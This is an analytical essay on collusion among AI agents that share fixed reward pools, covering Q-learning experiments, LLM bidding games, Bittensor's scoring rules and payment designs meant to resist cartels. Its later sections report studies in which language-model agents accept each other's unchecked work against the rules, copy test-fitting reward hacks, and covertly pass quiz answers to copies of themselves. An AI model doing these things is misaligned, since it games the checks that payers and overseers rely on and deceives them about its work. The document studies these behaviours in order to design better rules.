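An effort of 25 is more profitable for an agent whatever its partner does. While both agents choose at random, they learn the average profit from each effort, which is 28.3 for an effort of 5 and 41.7 for an effort of 25. Both then switch to 25, and each earns only 25. With a learning rate of 0.1, their estimate for an effort of 25 falls below 28.3 after 16 rounds. If both switch to 5 in the same round, each earns 45 and stays at 5, because 45 is higher than its estimate for an effort of 25.

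Low effort can then persist despite some experimentation. A program that tries 25 while its partner stays at 5 earns 58.3, but this raises its estimate for 25 only from about 28 to 31, still well below 45. It would need eight such trials to prefer 25. If the programs stop experimenting before then, they stay at low effort permanently.

#### Slow failure

Programs that keep experimenting should eventually abandon this kind of restraint. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove this for memoryless Q-learners in a class of two-player games that includes price competition. If the programs keep experimenting at a very low rate, they spend almost all their time at the Nash equilibrium in the long run. A companion paper from 2026 extends the analysis to other forms of competition, including markets where firms choose quantities.

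Reaching the equilibrium can take an extremely long time. In Xu and Zhao's simulations, the time needed grew faster than exponentially as the programs gave more weight to future profits. The delay comes from how a Q-learner values future profits. Suppose a program estimates that holding back will earn 45 a round. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values holding back at 450. If it tries an action that earns nothing, the update values that action at 0 + 0.9 × 450 = 405, because the calculation includes the discounted value of returning to holding back afterwards.

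Random trials inflate the programs' estimates of what bad actions earn. In Xu and Zhao's price games, the programs sometimes start undercutting each other, find that low prices earn less than they had estimated, and jump back to high prices. Each episode corrects some of the inflated estimates, but later random trials inflate them again. When Xu and Zhao stopped at least one program from trying unprofitable actions, prices reached the equilibrium in a manageable time.

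Some programs without memory do not get stuck at low output. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a small quantity market in which three learning algorithms all settled near the Nash equilibrium. Martin, Normann and colleagues (2025) got the same result in *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* when they removed their Q-learners' memory. These experiments differ from Waltman and Kaymak's in several ways, including how the programs tried out actions, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

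#### Programs with memory and unequal costs

Martin and colleagues' programs restricted output substantially when they could remember one round. The price was 91 minus total output, and each of the two firms paid 19 per unit to produce. Across 1,000 runs, the programs' combined output was about 40 units, compared with 48 in the Nash equilibrium and 36 under a monopoly. Their joint profit was about 1,275, which is 85% of the way from the Nash profit to the monopoly profit.

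Economists usually expect collusion to be harder for unequal firms, because such firms disagree about how much to produce and how to share the profit. Martin and colleagues lowered one firm's cost to as little as 1 while raising the other's to as much as 37, which kept total Nash output at 48. The programs produced more as the costs diverged, but still less than 48. They divided the profit roughly in proportion to what each firm could have guaranteed itself whatever its rival did.

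Martin and colleagues conclude that unequal markets may be relatively more prone to collusion when algorithms run them. This conclusion depends on comparing output with the monopoly level, which rises as the lower-cost firm's costs fall. In the most unequal market, joint profit was about 1,800, no higher than in the Nash equilibrium, so the firms gained little or nothing as a group.

In more than 60% of runs, neither firm could profit by changing its output for a single round. This suggests that many programs had learned to respond to cheating. However, the pricing programs described earlier passed similar tests and still lost to plans that lasted more than one round.

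#### Learners that experiment when profits are low

A different learning rule can make restraint the expected outcome. In Wang and Wu (2026), *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, each agent forms a belief about its rivals' strategies, plays a nearly optimal reply, and regularly checks the belief against what it observes, replacing it if it fails the check. Even if the belief passes, the agent occasionally replaces it at random, but less often when its expected profit is high.

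After a successful check, an agent experiments with probability ξ^f, where ξ is a small number and f rises with the agent's profit. If ξ is 0.01, an agent with f = 1 experiments after 1% of successful checks, and an agent with f = 2 after 0.01%. The agent with the lowest f is therefore the most likely to disturb an outcome. If f depends on profit in the same way for every agent, the outcomes that last longest are those that maximize the worst-off agent's profit.

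Wang and Wu prove that in repeated quantity markets, sufficiently patient agents with enough memory and accurate information all eventually earn more than the Nash profit. If the agents are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. A developer might adopt the agents' learning rule to avoid disturbing a profitable strategy, without intending to create a cartel.

### From ordinary demand to a fixed pool

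Most simulations of quantity competition use linear demand, where the price falls by the same amount for each extra unit. With a pool's price rule, V/X, both restraint and cheating on it pay much more:

| Two equal agents | Linear demand | Fixed pool |
|---|---|---|
| Cartel's output compared with Nash | 25% lower | almost 100% lower |
| Profit gain from a cartel | 12.5% | almost 100% |
| One-round gain from cheating on it | 12.5% | almost 100% |
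| Discount factor needed to deter cheating | 0.53 | 0.67 |

The last row assumes that the other agent responds to cheating by returning permanently to Nash output. By this measure, restraint is harder to maintain in a pool. But when agents in a pool happen to cut their effort together, their profits rise much more, which could help them discover restraint.

Convergence proofs for Cournot competition do not automatically carry over to reward pools either. In a pool, an agent's best reply first rises and then falls as its rivals' efforts increase, whereas under linear demand it only falls. Ghosh and Goldberg point out that several standard convergence arguments therefore fail. Shi and Zhang (2019), in *No-Regret Learning in Cournot Games*, prove that no-regret learners reach the Nash equilibrium when the price falls at a constant or increasing rate as output grows. Their theorem doesn't cover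 pools, where the price falls steeply at first and then levels off. Ben Mazziane and colleagues cite a result for no-regret learners in a pool that covers much of this case, but it concerns average profits, not the efforts in each round.

No published study seems to have tested whether Q-learners hold back effort in the share contest. The evidence from linear demand makes it plausible that they would, but gives little indication of how far effort would fall or how many agents could keep it low. A researcher could test this by changing only the price formula in an experiment such as Martin and colleagues'.

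### The Kelly mechanism

Share contests also occur in computer networks, where users bid for a resource of fixed size, such as bandwidth, under the Kelly mechanism. Each user pays its bid and receives a fraction of the resource equal to its bid divided by the sum of all bids. If a user's benefit is proportional to the amount it receives, its profit has the same formula as in a reward pool, with the bid in place of the cost of effort.

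The rule doesn't always give the resource to the users who value it most. Suppose one user values the whole resource at 100, and a very large number of small users value it at 50. The first user has a reason to limit its bid, because each increase raises the price of the part it already receives. In equilibrium it gets half of the resource, worth 50 to it, and the small users share the other half, worth 25 to them. The total value is 75, but it would be 100 if the first user got everything.

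Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis proved that every Nash equilibrium of the Kelly mechanism achieves at least three quarters of the greatest possible value, as *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) reports. The bound does not count bids as a loss, because it treats them as transfers from users to the resource's owner.

### Gemini agents bidding for shares

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents based on Google's Gemini Pro play this game. In the two-agent version, the whole resource was worth 2 to each agent. If both make the Nash bid of 0.5, each gets half the resource, worth 1, and makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but makes a profit of 0.9.

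Each agent ran in its own session and could not see the other's reasoning or send it messages. The instructions made a large difference:

| Instructions | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Maximise profit in this round only | Settled at the Nash equilibrium |
| Maximise total profit over all rounds | Changed their actions slowly, with results that depended on where they started |
| Maximise total profit, with an explanation of how to cooperate | Lowered their bids together and approached the highest joint profit |

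With no information about the number of rounds, the agents behaved erratically, switching between short-term and long-term play.

The third prompt contained almost the whole strategy. It explained that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, they would receive the same shares at a lower cost. It told the agent to signal cooperation with a low bid and match low bids from others, and added, "If they exploit you, punish them by bidding high in the next round." The experiment therefore shows that the agents could collude tacitly after a prompt explained how, but not that they would invent the strategy themselves. The neutral multi-round prompt provides little evidence that they would.

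The agents were fairly patient about lowering their bids together. In one game, the first agent cut its bid to 0.1 while the second cut its bid only to 0.2. The first agent made a profit of 0.57, about half its partner's 1.13. It could have earned 0.94 in the next round by raising its bid to 0.43 if its partner stayed at 0.2. Instead it stayed at 0.1, reasoning that its partner would probably match that bid once it saw it.

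#### A forced breach

Yao and colleagues also tested two agents in a quantity market with linear demand, where the Nash output is 5 each and the best joint output is 3.75 each. The agents started at 5 and both reached 3.75 by the fifth round. The researchers then forced one agent to produce 5.625, the most profitable way to cheat, and the other responded by producing 5.

Yao and colleagues interpret this as punishment, but most of the response could have been ordinary self-interest. An agent maximizing only that round's profit would also have raised its output, to 4.7, and choosing 5 instead reduced its profit by less than 1%. There is stronger evidence of cooperation in the next step, when the researchers cut the cheating agent's output to 2.5. The other agent went back to 3.75, although 6.25 would have earned it more that round.

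In another run, an agent raised its output slightly in the second-to-last round, then played its selfish best reply in the last. This partly matches the theory of games with a known ending, but that theory also predicts that the agents would never have started cooperating. When one agent valued the market slightly more than the other, they still produced equal amounts, but once the difference passed a certain size, they abruptly switched to selfish best replies.

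#### Seeing only the total

Larger groups also cooperated if each agent could see what every other agent did. Agents that saw only the total acted somewhat erratically and did not reach the best joint outcome. Yao and colleagues find this surprising, because the total is all an agent needs to calculate its own profit. They suggest that the agents rely on a sense of fairness.

A simpler possible explanation is that an agent that sees only the total cannot tell who is not holding back, just as the fruit pickers behind tall bushes could not. The agents in these experiments also did not know how many rivals they had, so they could not work out how much each should hold back for the restraint to be equal. Yao and colleagues do not report how often groups of each size cooperated, so the strength of the effect is uncertain.

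#### Who benefits from low bids

Yao and colleagues count only the agents' profits, so they call low bids the socially optimal outcome. This makes sense if a network's owner wants bids only to decide who gets the capacity. The two agents value the resource equally, so lower bids save them money without making the allocation worse.

Competition in this example was efficient in Johari and Tsitsiklis's sense, because the resource is worth 2 in total however the agents divide it. At the Nash bids, the agents' profits add up to 1, half of what they could earn together by bidding almost nothing, and the other 1 goes to the owner.

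In a reward pool, agents bid with effort, which is the work the payer wants. If each agent cuts its effort from 0.5 to 0.1, the payer gets 80% less work for the same money.

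## Agents that score one another's work

Agents can also take a payer's money by raising their scores without contributing more, as Michael Smith did by using bots to generate fake plays. Agents that judge one another's work can do this without bots by giving each other points.

### Swapping points

Suppose ten agents share a pool of 100 and each does 9 units of work, the equilibrium amount when a unit costs 1. With honest scoring, each agent scores 9 and receives 10. Two of them, A and B, then agree to add 9 points to each other's scores. Each of their scores rises to 18 and the total rises from 90 to 108, so each receives 100 × 18/108 = 16.7. The other eight agents drop to 8.3 each. Together, A and B gain 13.3 at the others' expense.

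In a group of ten, a slowdown is profitable only for a cartel of at least eight, but two agents can profit by swapping points. They need no agreement if one owner runs both accounts, and even with separate owners, the swap is easier to keep up than a slowdown. If B takes A's points and gives none back, B receives 18.2 instead of 16.7, a one-time gain of 1.5, but it loses 6.7 in every later round if A then stops giving it points. As long as everyone works as before, a discount factor δ of 0.19 is enough to keep B returning the points, compared with 0.91 for a slowdown by all ten agents.

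However, A and B have little reason to keep working. When the scores of the other eight agents and the partner add up to 81, an agent's most profitable score is 9, whether it works for the points or gets them free. A and B can therefore stop working, keep their 9 free points each and still receive 10 each. The other eight are then in the same position as before A and B had free points, but the payer gets 18 fewer units of work.

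If all ten agents receive b free points, agent i's profit becomes

uᵢ = V·(xᵢ + b)/(X + nb) − c·xᵢ

In equilibrium each agent still scores 9, but less of the score comes from work:

| Free points per agent | Work per agent | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Each agent's share stays at a tenth, while each free point replaces a unit of work. With 9 free points, the agents reach the cartel outcome, and none could gain by working harder. They still need a reason to hand out the points, because each point an agent gives a rival shrinks its own share. Doubling every honest score would change nothing, because the factor of two cancels out of the formula.

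### How Bittensor divides its rewards

Bittensor is a network that pays newly issued tokens for AI work, such as generating text or images. *Incentivizing Intelligence*, by Hu, Dawn and Shaabana, describes an early design in which AI systems ranked one another and high-ranking systems gained more weight in the network. Bittensor now divides the roles between miners, who do the work, and validators, who score it. A validator's influence depends on its stake, which is the tokens it has locked up or that others have assigned to it.

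The network consists of subnets. Each subnet is a separate market for one kind of task and has its own token. In March 2026 there were 128 subnets, with up to 256 participants each (*Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, 2026). According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, a young subnet sets aside one token for its participants every 12 seconds and pays out the accumulated 360 tokens about every 72 minutes. By default, the subnet's owner gets 18%, the miners 41%, and the validators and their backers 41%. The miners therefore share about 148 tokens per payout, regardless of how much they produce. As with Bitcoin, token holders fund the pool.

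A validator divides its points among the miners so that they add up to one. For each miner, the software then finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support, and cuts any score above that level down to it. A miner's share of the pool is proportional to its remaining points, weighted by the validators' stakes. Bittensor gives an example with three validators and three miners:

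| | Stake | Miner 1 | Miner 2 | Miner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator 1's scores | 40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Validator 2's scores | 35 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Validator 3's scores | 25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Highest score with majority support | | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of the pool without clipping | | 33.5% | 34.5% | 32.0% |
| Share of the pool with clipping | | 26.1% | 41.0% | 32.8% |

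If Validator 1 secretly owned Miner 1, clipping would remove much of the benefit of scoring it highly. Validator 1 would also lose pay, because validators earn in proportion to their stake and to the points left after clipping. If these scores stayed the same, Validator 1 would get 35.8% of the validators' pay with 40% of the stake, while Validator 2 would get 41.8% with 35%.

The protection disappears if the dishonest validator holds a majority of the stake. With stakes of 51, 29 and 20 and the same scores, Validator 1's 0.60 becomes the highest score with majority support, and Miner 1 takes 50% of the pool.

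A minority coalition can gain stake more easily when honest validators disagree. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, named after the scoring rule, simulates an honest group with 60% of the stake against a coalition that favours its own miners. If validators on the same side score alike, the honest group keeps its share of the stake by producing 60% of the useful work. But if scores typically vary by 40% around their average, it must produce 73%, because false scores are harder to tell from ordinary disagreement. With that much variation, a coalition that has 40% of the stake and does 30% of the useful work could gain a majority over time.

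The software also deletes any score that an account gives itself, unless the account belongs to the subnet's owner. That doesn't stop someone from running a validator and a miner under different accounts.

### Do better miners earn more?

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed 6.7 million daily records from March 2023 to February 2025, from all 64 subnets active at the time. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held about 90% of the stake and received about 24% of the rewards. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts could have formed a majority by stake. Clipping works only against minorities, so a few validators acting together could have set the scores in many subnets.

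Lui and Sun also found that rewards followed stake much more closely than quality. Among miners, reward had a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 with stake and 0.1 to 0.3 with quality. Among validators, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.95 with stake and about 0.5 with quality.

The miners' result is weaker evidence than it looks. Lui and Sun measured a miner's quality by its "trust", which Bittensor defines as the fraction of the miner's points that remains after clipping. A miner that every validator scores at 1% has perfect trust but earns almost nothing, so the correlation between trust and pay could be low even if every validator scored honestly. A miner's own stake isn't part of the formula for its pay, so the two may be correlated partly because successful miners keep the tokens they earn. The concentration of stake among validators is a more solid finding. It is also more worrying, because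 validators' stakes determine whose scores count.

### Copying the other validators' scores

Evaluating miners costs money, and for a long time validators could see one another's scores as soon as they were submitted, so some copied scores instead of evaluating miners themselves. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, large copiers calculated which scores would best match the majority and earned more per token staked than any honest validator. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper by the network's developers, explains why. A validator earns nothing extra for scoring a miner above the majority level and earns less for scoring below it, so in a single round it earns the most by reporting the majority's scores.

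Validators can copy scores without any agreement between them, and without anyone punishing those that evaluate miners honestly. But if every validator copied the last round's scores, a miner's pay would no longer depend on its current work, much as when everyone gives everyone top marks.

Bittensor lets subnet owners hide new scores for one or more payout periods. Copiers then have only old scores, which no longer match the majority's if the miners' performance has changed. If the correct scores have a 50% chance of changing between rounds, a copier is wrong half the time, so evaluating honestly is more profitable than copying when it costs less than half of what an evaluator loses for a wrong report. If the best miners stay the same for weeks, old scores remain accurate and hiding the new ones achieves little.

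The working paper also points out that a validator that doesn't want to evaluate miners would earn more by copying than by assigning its stake to an honest validator, even if copiers earn 10% less than honest validators. The honest validator would typically keep 18% of the earnings as a fee.

### Changes to the rules since 2025

Bittensor no longer calculates the trust measure that Lui and Sun used for miners. Subnet owners can now change how the pool is split, as long as miners get at least 33% and validators at most 50%.

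The network has also changed how it divides TAO, its main token, among the subnets. Bittensor's *Emission* explains that between November 2025 and June 2026 a subnet's share depended on how much TAO people were moving into it. Since June 2026 it has depended on the average price of the subnet's token, with a reduction for subnets that direct miners' pay to the subnet owner's accounts. A newer rule shifts rewards towards the subnets with the largest shares. The subnet ranked 32nd keeps half of its weight, a subnet with twice the 32nd's share keeps 89%, and a subnet with half the 32nd's share keeps 11%.

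In May 2026 the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves announced that it would cut off some subnets altogether, as TAO Daily's *Bittensor Will Start Blocking Emissions on Bad-Actor Subnets Next Week* reports. The targets included subnets that had no code and used their stake to pass rewards to their own miners, which is the point-swapping problem on the scale of a whole market.

Paying subnets by token price gives outsiders some influence over the scores. If traders notice that a subnet's validators and miners are colluding to inflate scores, they can sell its token, which reduces the TAO the subnet receives. But prices reflect traders' expectations, and traders may know little about the quality of the work.

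Validators can check some work by repeating part of it, so they don't have to judge its quality. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a subnet where miners jointly train a language model, each handling some of its layers. A validator picks a miner at random, without the miner knowing, and repeats part of its calculations. If the results match, the miner's score is the number of training steps it completed. This only works if miners follow a set procedure, so they can't try out better training methods. The check makes it hard to claim work that nobody did, but the miners could still all do less and share the same pool.

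### Two models that check each other

Language models have also learned to approve each other's work in a game designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026). *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports that this happened in 94% of their runs across ten models, and uses the same game to test what makes the models stop.

Two agents each look for bugs in a piece of code, then judge whether the other did its task correctly. The rules allow an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, which is at least 2,000 characters long. The agents can exchange only two messages of 200 characters each, so they can never share a full log and should always reject. But an agent earns 10 points if its verdict on its partner is correct, and another 10 if its partner's verdict on it is correct. Since most of the work is correct, accepting usually earns more points than rejecting.

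Cahyono let pairs play until both agents had accepted in the same round twice. He then saved their histories and resumed each one under different conditions, with 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
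| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty for accepting, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |

The reward was necessary to start the habit, since pairs that had never received one always followed the rule. Removing the reward after the habit had formed had little effect. The penalty was a mild test, because it only cancelled the 10 points an agent earned by correctly accepting.

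#### A new partner

Replacing one agent after the reward had stopped ended mutual acceptance, but only because the newcomer always rejected the other agent's work. The remaining agent still accepted 73%, 99% and 56% of the newcomer's work in the three models. When the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept too. Within five rounds, GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced agent were accepting each other's work in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always came to accept each other's work, even when both agents were new.

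Unlike the re-matched pricing programs, Cahyono's agents had learned something they could apply to any partner, namely that a summary was good enough.

#### Memory and the cause of the problem

Wiping the agents' memories ended the behaviour in every run, but removing only part of them was less reliable. Deleting past messages stopped GPT-6-Luna from accepting, reduced joint acceptance to 45% for Gemini and made no difference to DeepSeek. In a small extra test, GPT-6-Luna agents could remember only their last five rounds. Joint acceptance gradually stopped as they forgot the rewarded rounds, while agents with full memories were still accepting at the same rate ten rounds later.

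Cahyono also repaired the task by letting the agents send complete logs, and then planted errors in one agent's work. The experienced agents accepted the faulty work in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases for the three models, so they had not become willing to approve whatever they were given.

#### Is this collusion?

This probably isn't collusion in the strict sense, although Cahyono calls it that and a few Gemini and DeepSeek pairs did explicitly agree to accept each other's work. An agent earns its 10 points for a correct verdict whatever its partner does, so it has no need to fear retaliation. GPT-6-Luna agents also did few favours for their partners. They lied to an auditor to protect a partner in none of 60 chances, and accepted wrong work in only 2 of the 27 cases where the partner admitted that it might be wrong and asked for a favour.

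The agents were not competing for a fixed pool either, so accepting a partner's work did not reduce their own reward. In a share contest, each approval would reduce the judge's own share, which should make approval without a favour in return less common. Whether the behaviour persists may also depend on the task. When GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had stopped nearly ended the behaviour, although Cahyono had only five histories for that test.

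### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also learn to inflate scores just by seeing others do it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. Agents that wrote such code anyway counted as cheating.

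When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read one another's earlier submissions, which the system labelled accepted if they passed the tests. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but Vaid found the effect in all the OpenAI models and both open models tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This ranking of models may not hold elsewhere, as Vaid mentions that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

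Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw one cheated too. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. With a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when the system had already accepted it.

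Vaid also placed a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the later figure was 12%. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. A new agent that took over with only the first agent's notes was barely affected.

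#### Imitation without a deal

Vaid's agents were imitating one another rather than colluding. They gained nothing from their teammates' cheating and faced no punishment for staying honest. The examples seem to have suggested to them that cheating was allowed and shown them how to do it. One sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat before they had seen anyone else do it. A working cheat from an unnamed source also raised the number of lone agents that cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60.

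In a shared pool, agents would have a financial reason to imitate as well. If nine of the ten agents in the earlier example added 9 points to their scores, the honest one would receive 5.3 instead of 10. It could recover its share by doing the same, or it could expose the others, which Vaid's agents had no financial reason to do. Imitation could therefore lead to the same inflated scores as a deal. To distinguish imitation from collusion, a payer could make one agent stop inflating its partner's score. A colluding partner would then stop inflating that agent's score, while an imitator would probably continue.

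Copies of the same model can also coordinate without a deal or an example to follow. In *More than Independent* (2026), agents answered a quiz with a shared wiki available, but the rules forbade them to share answers. Nobody told them that the other players were copies of the same model, but they still passed answers by guessing which page titles the others would choose. Across five models, the average collusion rate rose from 17% in pairs to 56% among 128 copies. Tests on pairs predicted the rate closely for groups of up to 16, but underestimated it for groups of 32 or more, because later agents could also follow what earlier ones had written. Groups that mixed different models colluded less than the average of the single-model groups, as each model formed its own community.

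## Payment rules that make collusion less profitable

Agents that share a fixed pool can profit by slowing down together because the payer pays out the whole pool no matter how little they do. The most direct remedy is to pay out less when the group does less.

### A pool with a target

Suppose the payer sets a target X₀ for total effort and pays agent i

V·xᵢ/max(X, X₀)

where max(X, X₀) is the larger of the actual total and the target. Once the agents reach the target, this is an ordinary share contest. Below it, the denominator stays at X₀, so each unit of work earns a fixed V/X₀, as under a piece rate, and the payer keeps the rest of the pool.

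In an example with two agents, V = 100 and c = 1, the target is 50, which is the total they would supply if they competed. Below the target, each unit earns 2 and costs 1, so a total supply of X gives the agents a joint profit of 2X − X = X. Above it, their joint profit is 100 − X.

| Total effort | Plain pool: payer pays | Plain pool: joint profit | Target of 50: payer pays | Target of 50: joint profit |
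|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 98 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 70 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 30 |

A cartel's best plan is now to do 50 units of work and keep 50, the same amount the agents would get as rivals. Each agent would also choose 25 units of effort on its own. If its partner does 25 units, doing one unit less loses the agent 2 in pay and saves only 1 in effort, while doing one unit more adds 0.98 in pay and takes 1 more in effort.

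If the agents still do too little because they have learned badly, the payer loses much less than before. Two agents at an effort of 1 each would collect 4 between them instead of 100. Like the mining rules that let the payer keep part of the reward, this rule also gives agents no reason to split or merge their accounts.

The payer can also set the target above the competitive total. With a target of 80, each unit up to the target earns 1.25, so the two agents supply 80 units and make a combined profit of 20. They may divide the work unequally, because any split in which neither agent supplies more than 64 units is an equilibrium. At a target of 100, the pay only covers the cost of the work, and at a higher target neither agent works.

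### Misjudged costs and inflated scores

To choose a good target, the payer needs to know roughly what the agents' costs are. For example, if each unit actually costs 2.5, two agents in a plain pool still do 10 units each, but with a target of 50 they do nothing, because no unit earns more than 2.

A target of 50 is too low if each unit costs only 0.5. Two competing agents would supply 100 units in total, but by colluding they could stop at 50 and raise their joint profit from 50 to 75. They could sustain this with a discount factor δ of only 0.26, whereas a complete slowdown in a plain pool requires 0.67. The same target is also too low for ten agents with a unit cost of 1. They would supply 90 units if they competed, so by colluding they could cut their work by almost half and still collect the full pool.

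A payer could start with a low target and raise it whenever the agents exceed it, but once the agents noticed this, they would have the same reason to hold back as Roy's factory workers, who expected high output to bring a rate cut.

Inflated scores are a bigger problem. In a plain pool, an agent that gives a rival a free point shrinks its own share. With a target, it loses nothing as long as the total score stays below the target, because the denominator doesn't change. Two agents could therefore do no work, give each other 25 points and collect the whole 100. A target suits work that the payer can measure itself but is a poor choice when agents score one another.

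### Piece rates and prizes

A simple piece rate removes the joint reason to slow down, and the fruit pickers worked much faster under one. Its drawback is that the payer cannot predict the bill. At a rate of 2 per unit, a payer who expects 50 units and receives 80 owes 160, whereas the target rule never costs more than 100.

Another option is to give the whole sum to the best performer. If two equally able agents compete and luck plays no part, they spend 100 on effort between them on average, twice as much as in the shared pool. But collusion is easier to sustain, because competing agents now earn an average profit of zero instead of 25 each, which makes returning to competition a harsher threat. For a complete slowdown, δ only has to be 0.5 or higher, and the agents could also take turns winning.

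A single prize can also discourage weaker agents from entering. Luo, Kanhere and colleagues (2017), in *Crowdsourcing with Tullock Contests*, note that in a contest where the best performer always wins, only the two strongest contestants enter if everyone knows everyone's ability. They propose a lottery instead, in which an agent's chance of winning equals its share of total contributions and the prize grows with the winner's contribution.

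In their main example, two agents each have a private cost between 1 and 2, and each additional unit of contribution costs more than the last. If a unit of contribution is worth 1 to the payer, the best fixed prize is 0.085, which brings in contributions worth 0.17 and leaves the payer a profit of 0.085. With the variable prize, an agent with cost c contributes 1/(4c − 2), which is 0.5 for the lowest-cost agent and 0.17 for the highest-cost agent. Luo and colleagues put the payer's profit at 3.5 times that of the best fixed prize. Their contribution formula, however, gives contributions of 0.55, an average prize of 0.27 and a profit of 0.27, which is about 3.2 times the profit from the best fixed prize.

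An agent's contribution in this scheme doesn't depend on how many rivals it has, because the payer raises the prize to make up for each agent's smaller chance of winning. This makes a large contest expensive.

The calculation assumes that each agent acts alone. Suppose both agents have the lowest cost and know it. If they compete, each contributes 0.5, and the winner's prize of 0.51 barely covers their combined costs of 0.50. If one stays out, the other wins the same prize for certain at a cost of 0.25, leaving 0.26 for them to share. The payer then pays 0.51 for a contribution worth 0.50. The variable prize prevents the agents from collecting much for doing nothing, but one can still profitably pay the other to stay out.

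| Rule | Payer's bill | Effort | Entry | Exposure to collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pool | Fixed | Moderate | Attracts weaker agents, but each newcomer shrinks the other shares | High |
| Pool with a target | Capped | At least as high as in a plain pool if the target is right | Newcomers shrink shares only above the target | Low if the payer knows costs and can trust scores |
| Piece rate | Open-ended | Depends on the rate | Newcomers take nothing from others | Low unless agents fear a rate cut |
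| Prize for the best performer | Fixed | High between equals | Deters weaker agents | High |
| Prize that grows with the winner's contribution | Varies | High | Attracts weaker agents | Agents can gain by standing aside |

### Side contracts

Economists have studied more generally what a payer can do about agreements it can't see. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper that preceded a better-known 1986 article, is the starting point. In the paper, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the payer can't tell which. A supervisor tests a sample and reports how many are faulty.

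A supervisor who gets a fixed wage and can't be bribed has no reason to lie, so the payer can encourage careful work by cutting the worker's pay for each reported fault. But if secret bribes are possible, a worker who would lose 10 for a reported fault can offer the supervisor 5 to stay silent, and both gain. Tirole shows that in the extreme case, where the supervisor can always hide faults and the payer sees only that the parts arrived, the payer might as well not hire a supervisor.

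The payer does better if it can observe even a rough sign of quality for itself, such as later complaints, and link the supervisor's pay to that sign. In pools where agents score one another, they can use points instead of money as bribes.

Tirole also argues that long relationships make such deals easier to enforce. This may be one reason organisations hire outside consultants, move officials between posts, and rely on fixed rules instead of a supervisor's judgement. As evidence of the problem, he cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in French public organisations usually sided with their workers and told management little.

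Side contracts between agents can also help the payer. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1990 that the effect depends on what the agents know. If they can see one another's effort and make binding agreements about it, they can hold each other to working hard, which the payer cannot do. If they see only the results that the payer sees, their agreements tend to undo the payer's incentives. For example, two agents competing for a bonus could agree to split it whoever wins. A payer that rewards a group for its total output may therefore want the members to watch one another closely, while a payer with a plain fixed pool has reason to worry if they do.

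Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort added in 1997 that colluding agents may not know one another's costs. Each agent then has a reason to mislead the others when they negotiate, so they fail to reach some deals that would benefit all of them. Laffont and Martimort look for payment rules that are collusion-proof, meaning that the agents cannot gain from any side contract they could agree on. The target rule meets a simple version of this standard if the target is set correctly, because even agents that know everything about one another gain nothing from slowing down together.

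### A reward for reporting a colluder

A payer can also try to turn colluders against each other. In the earlier example of swapped points, A and B each receive 16.7 per round instead of 10. With a δ of 0.9, the extra 6.7 per round is worth 67 to each of them from this round onwards.

Suppose A can prove the deal to the payer before payday, and the payer then permanently cancels the swapped points. A loses the 67, so a reward of 70 makes reporting worthwhile. Knowing this, B has reason not to trust A.

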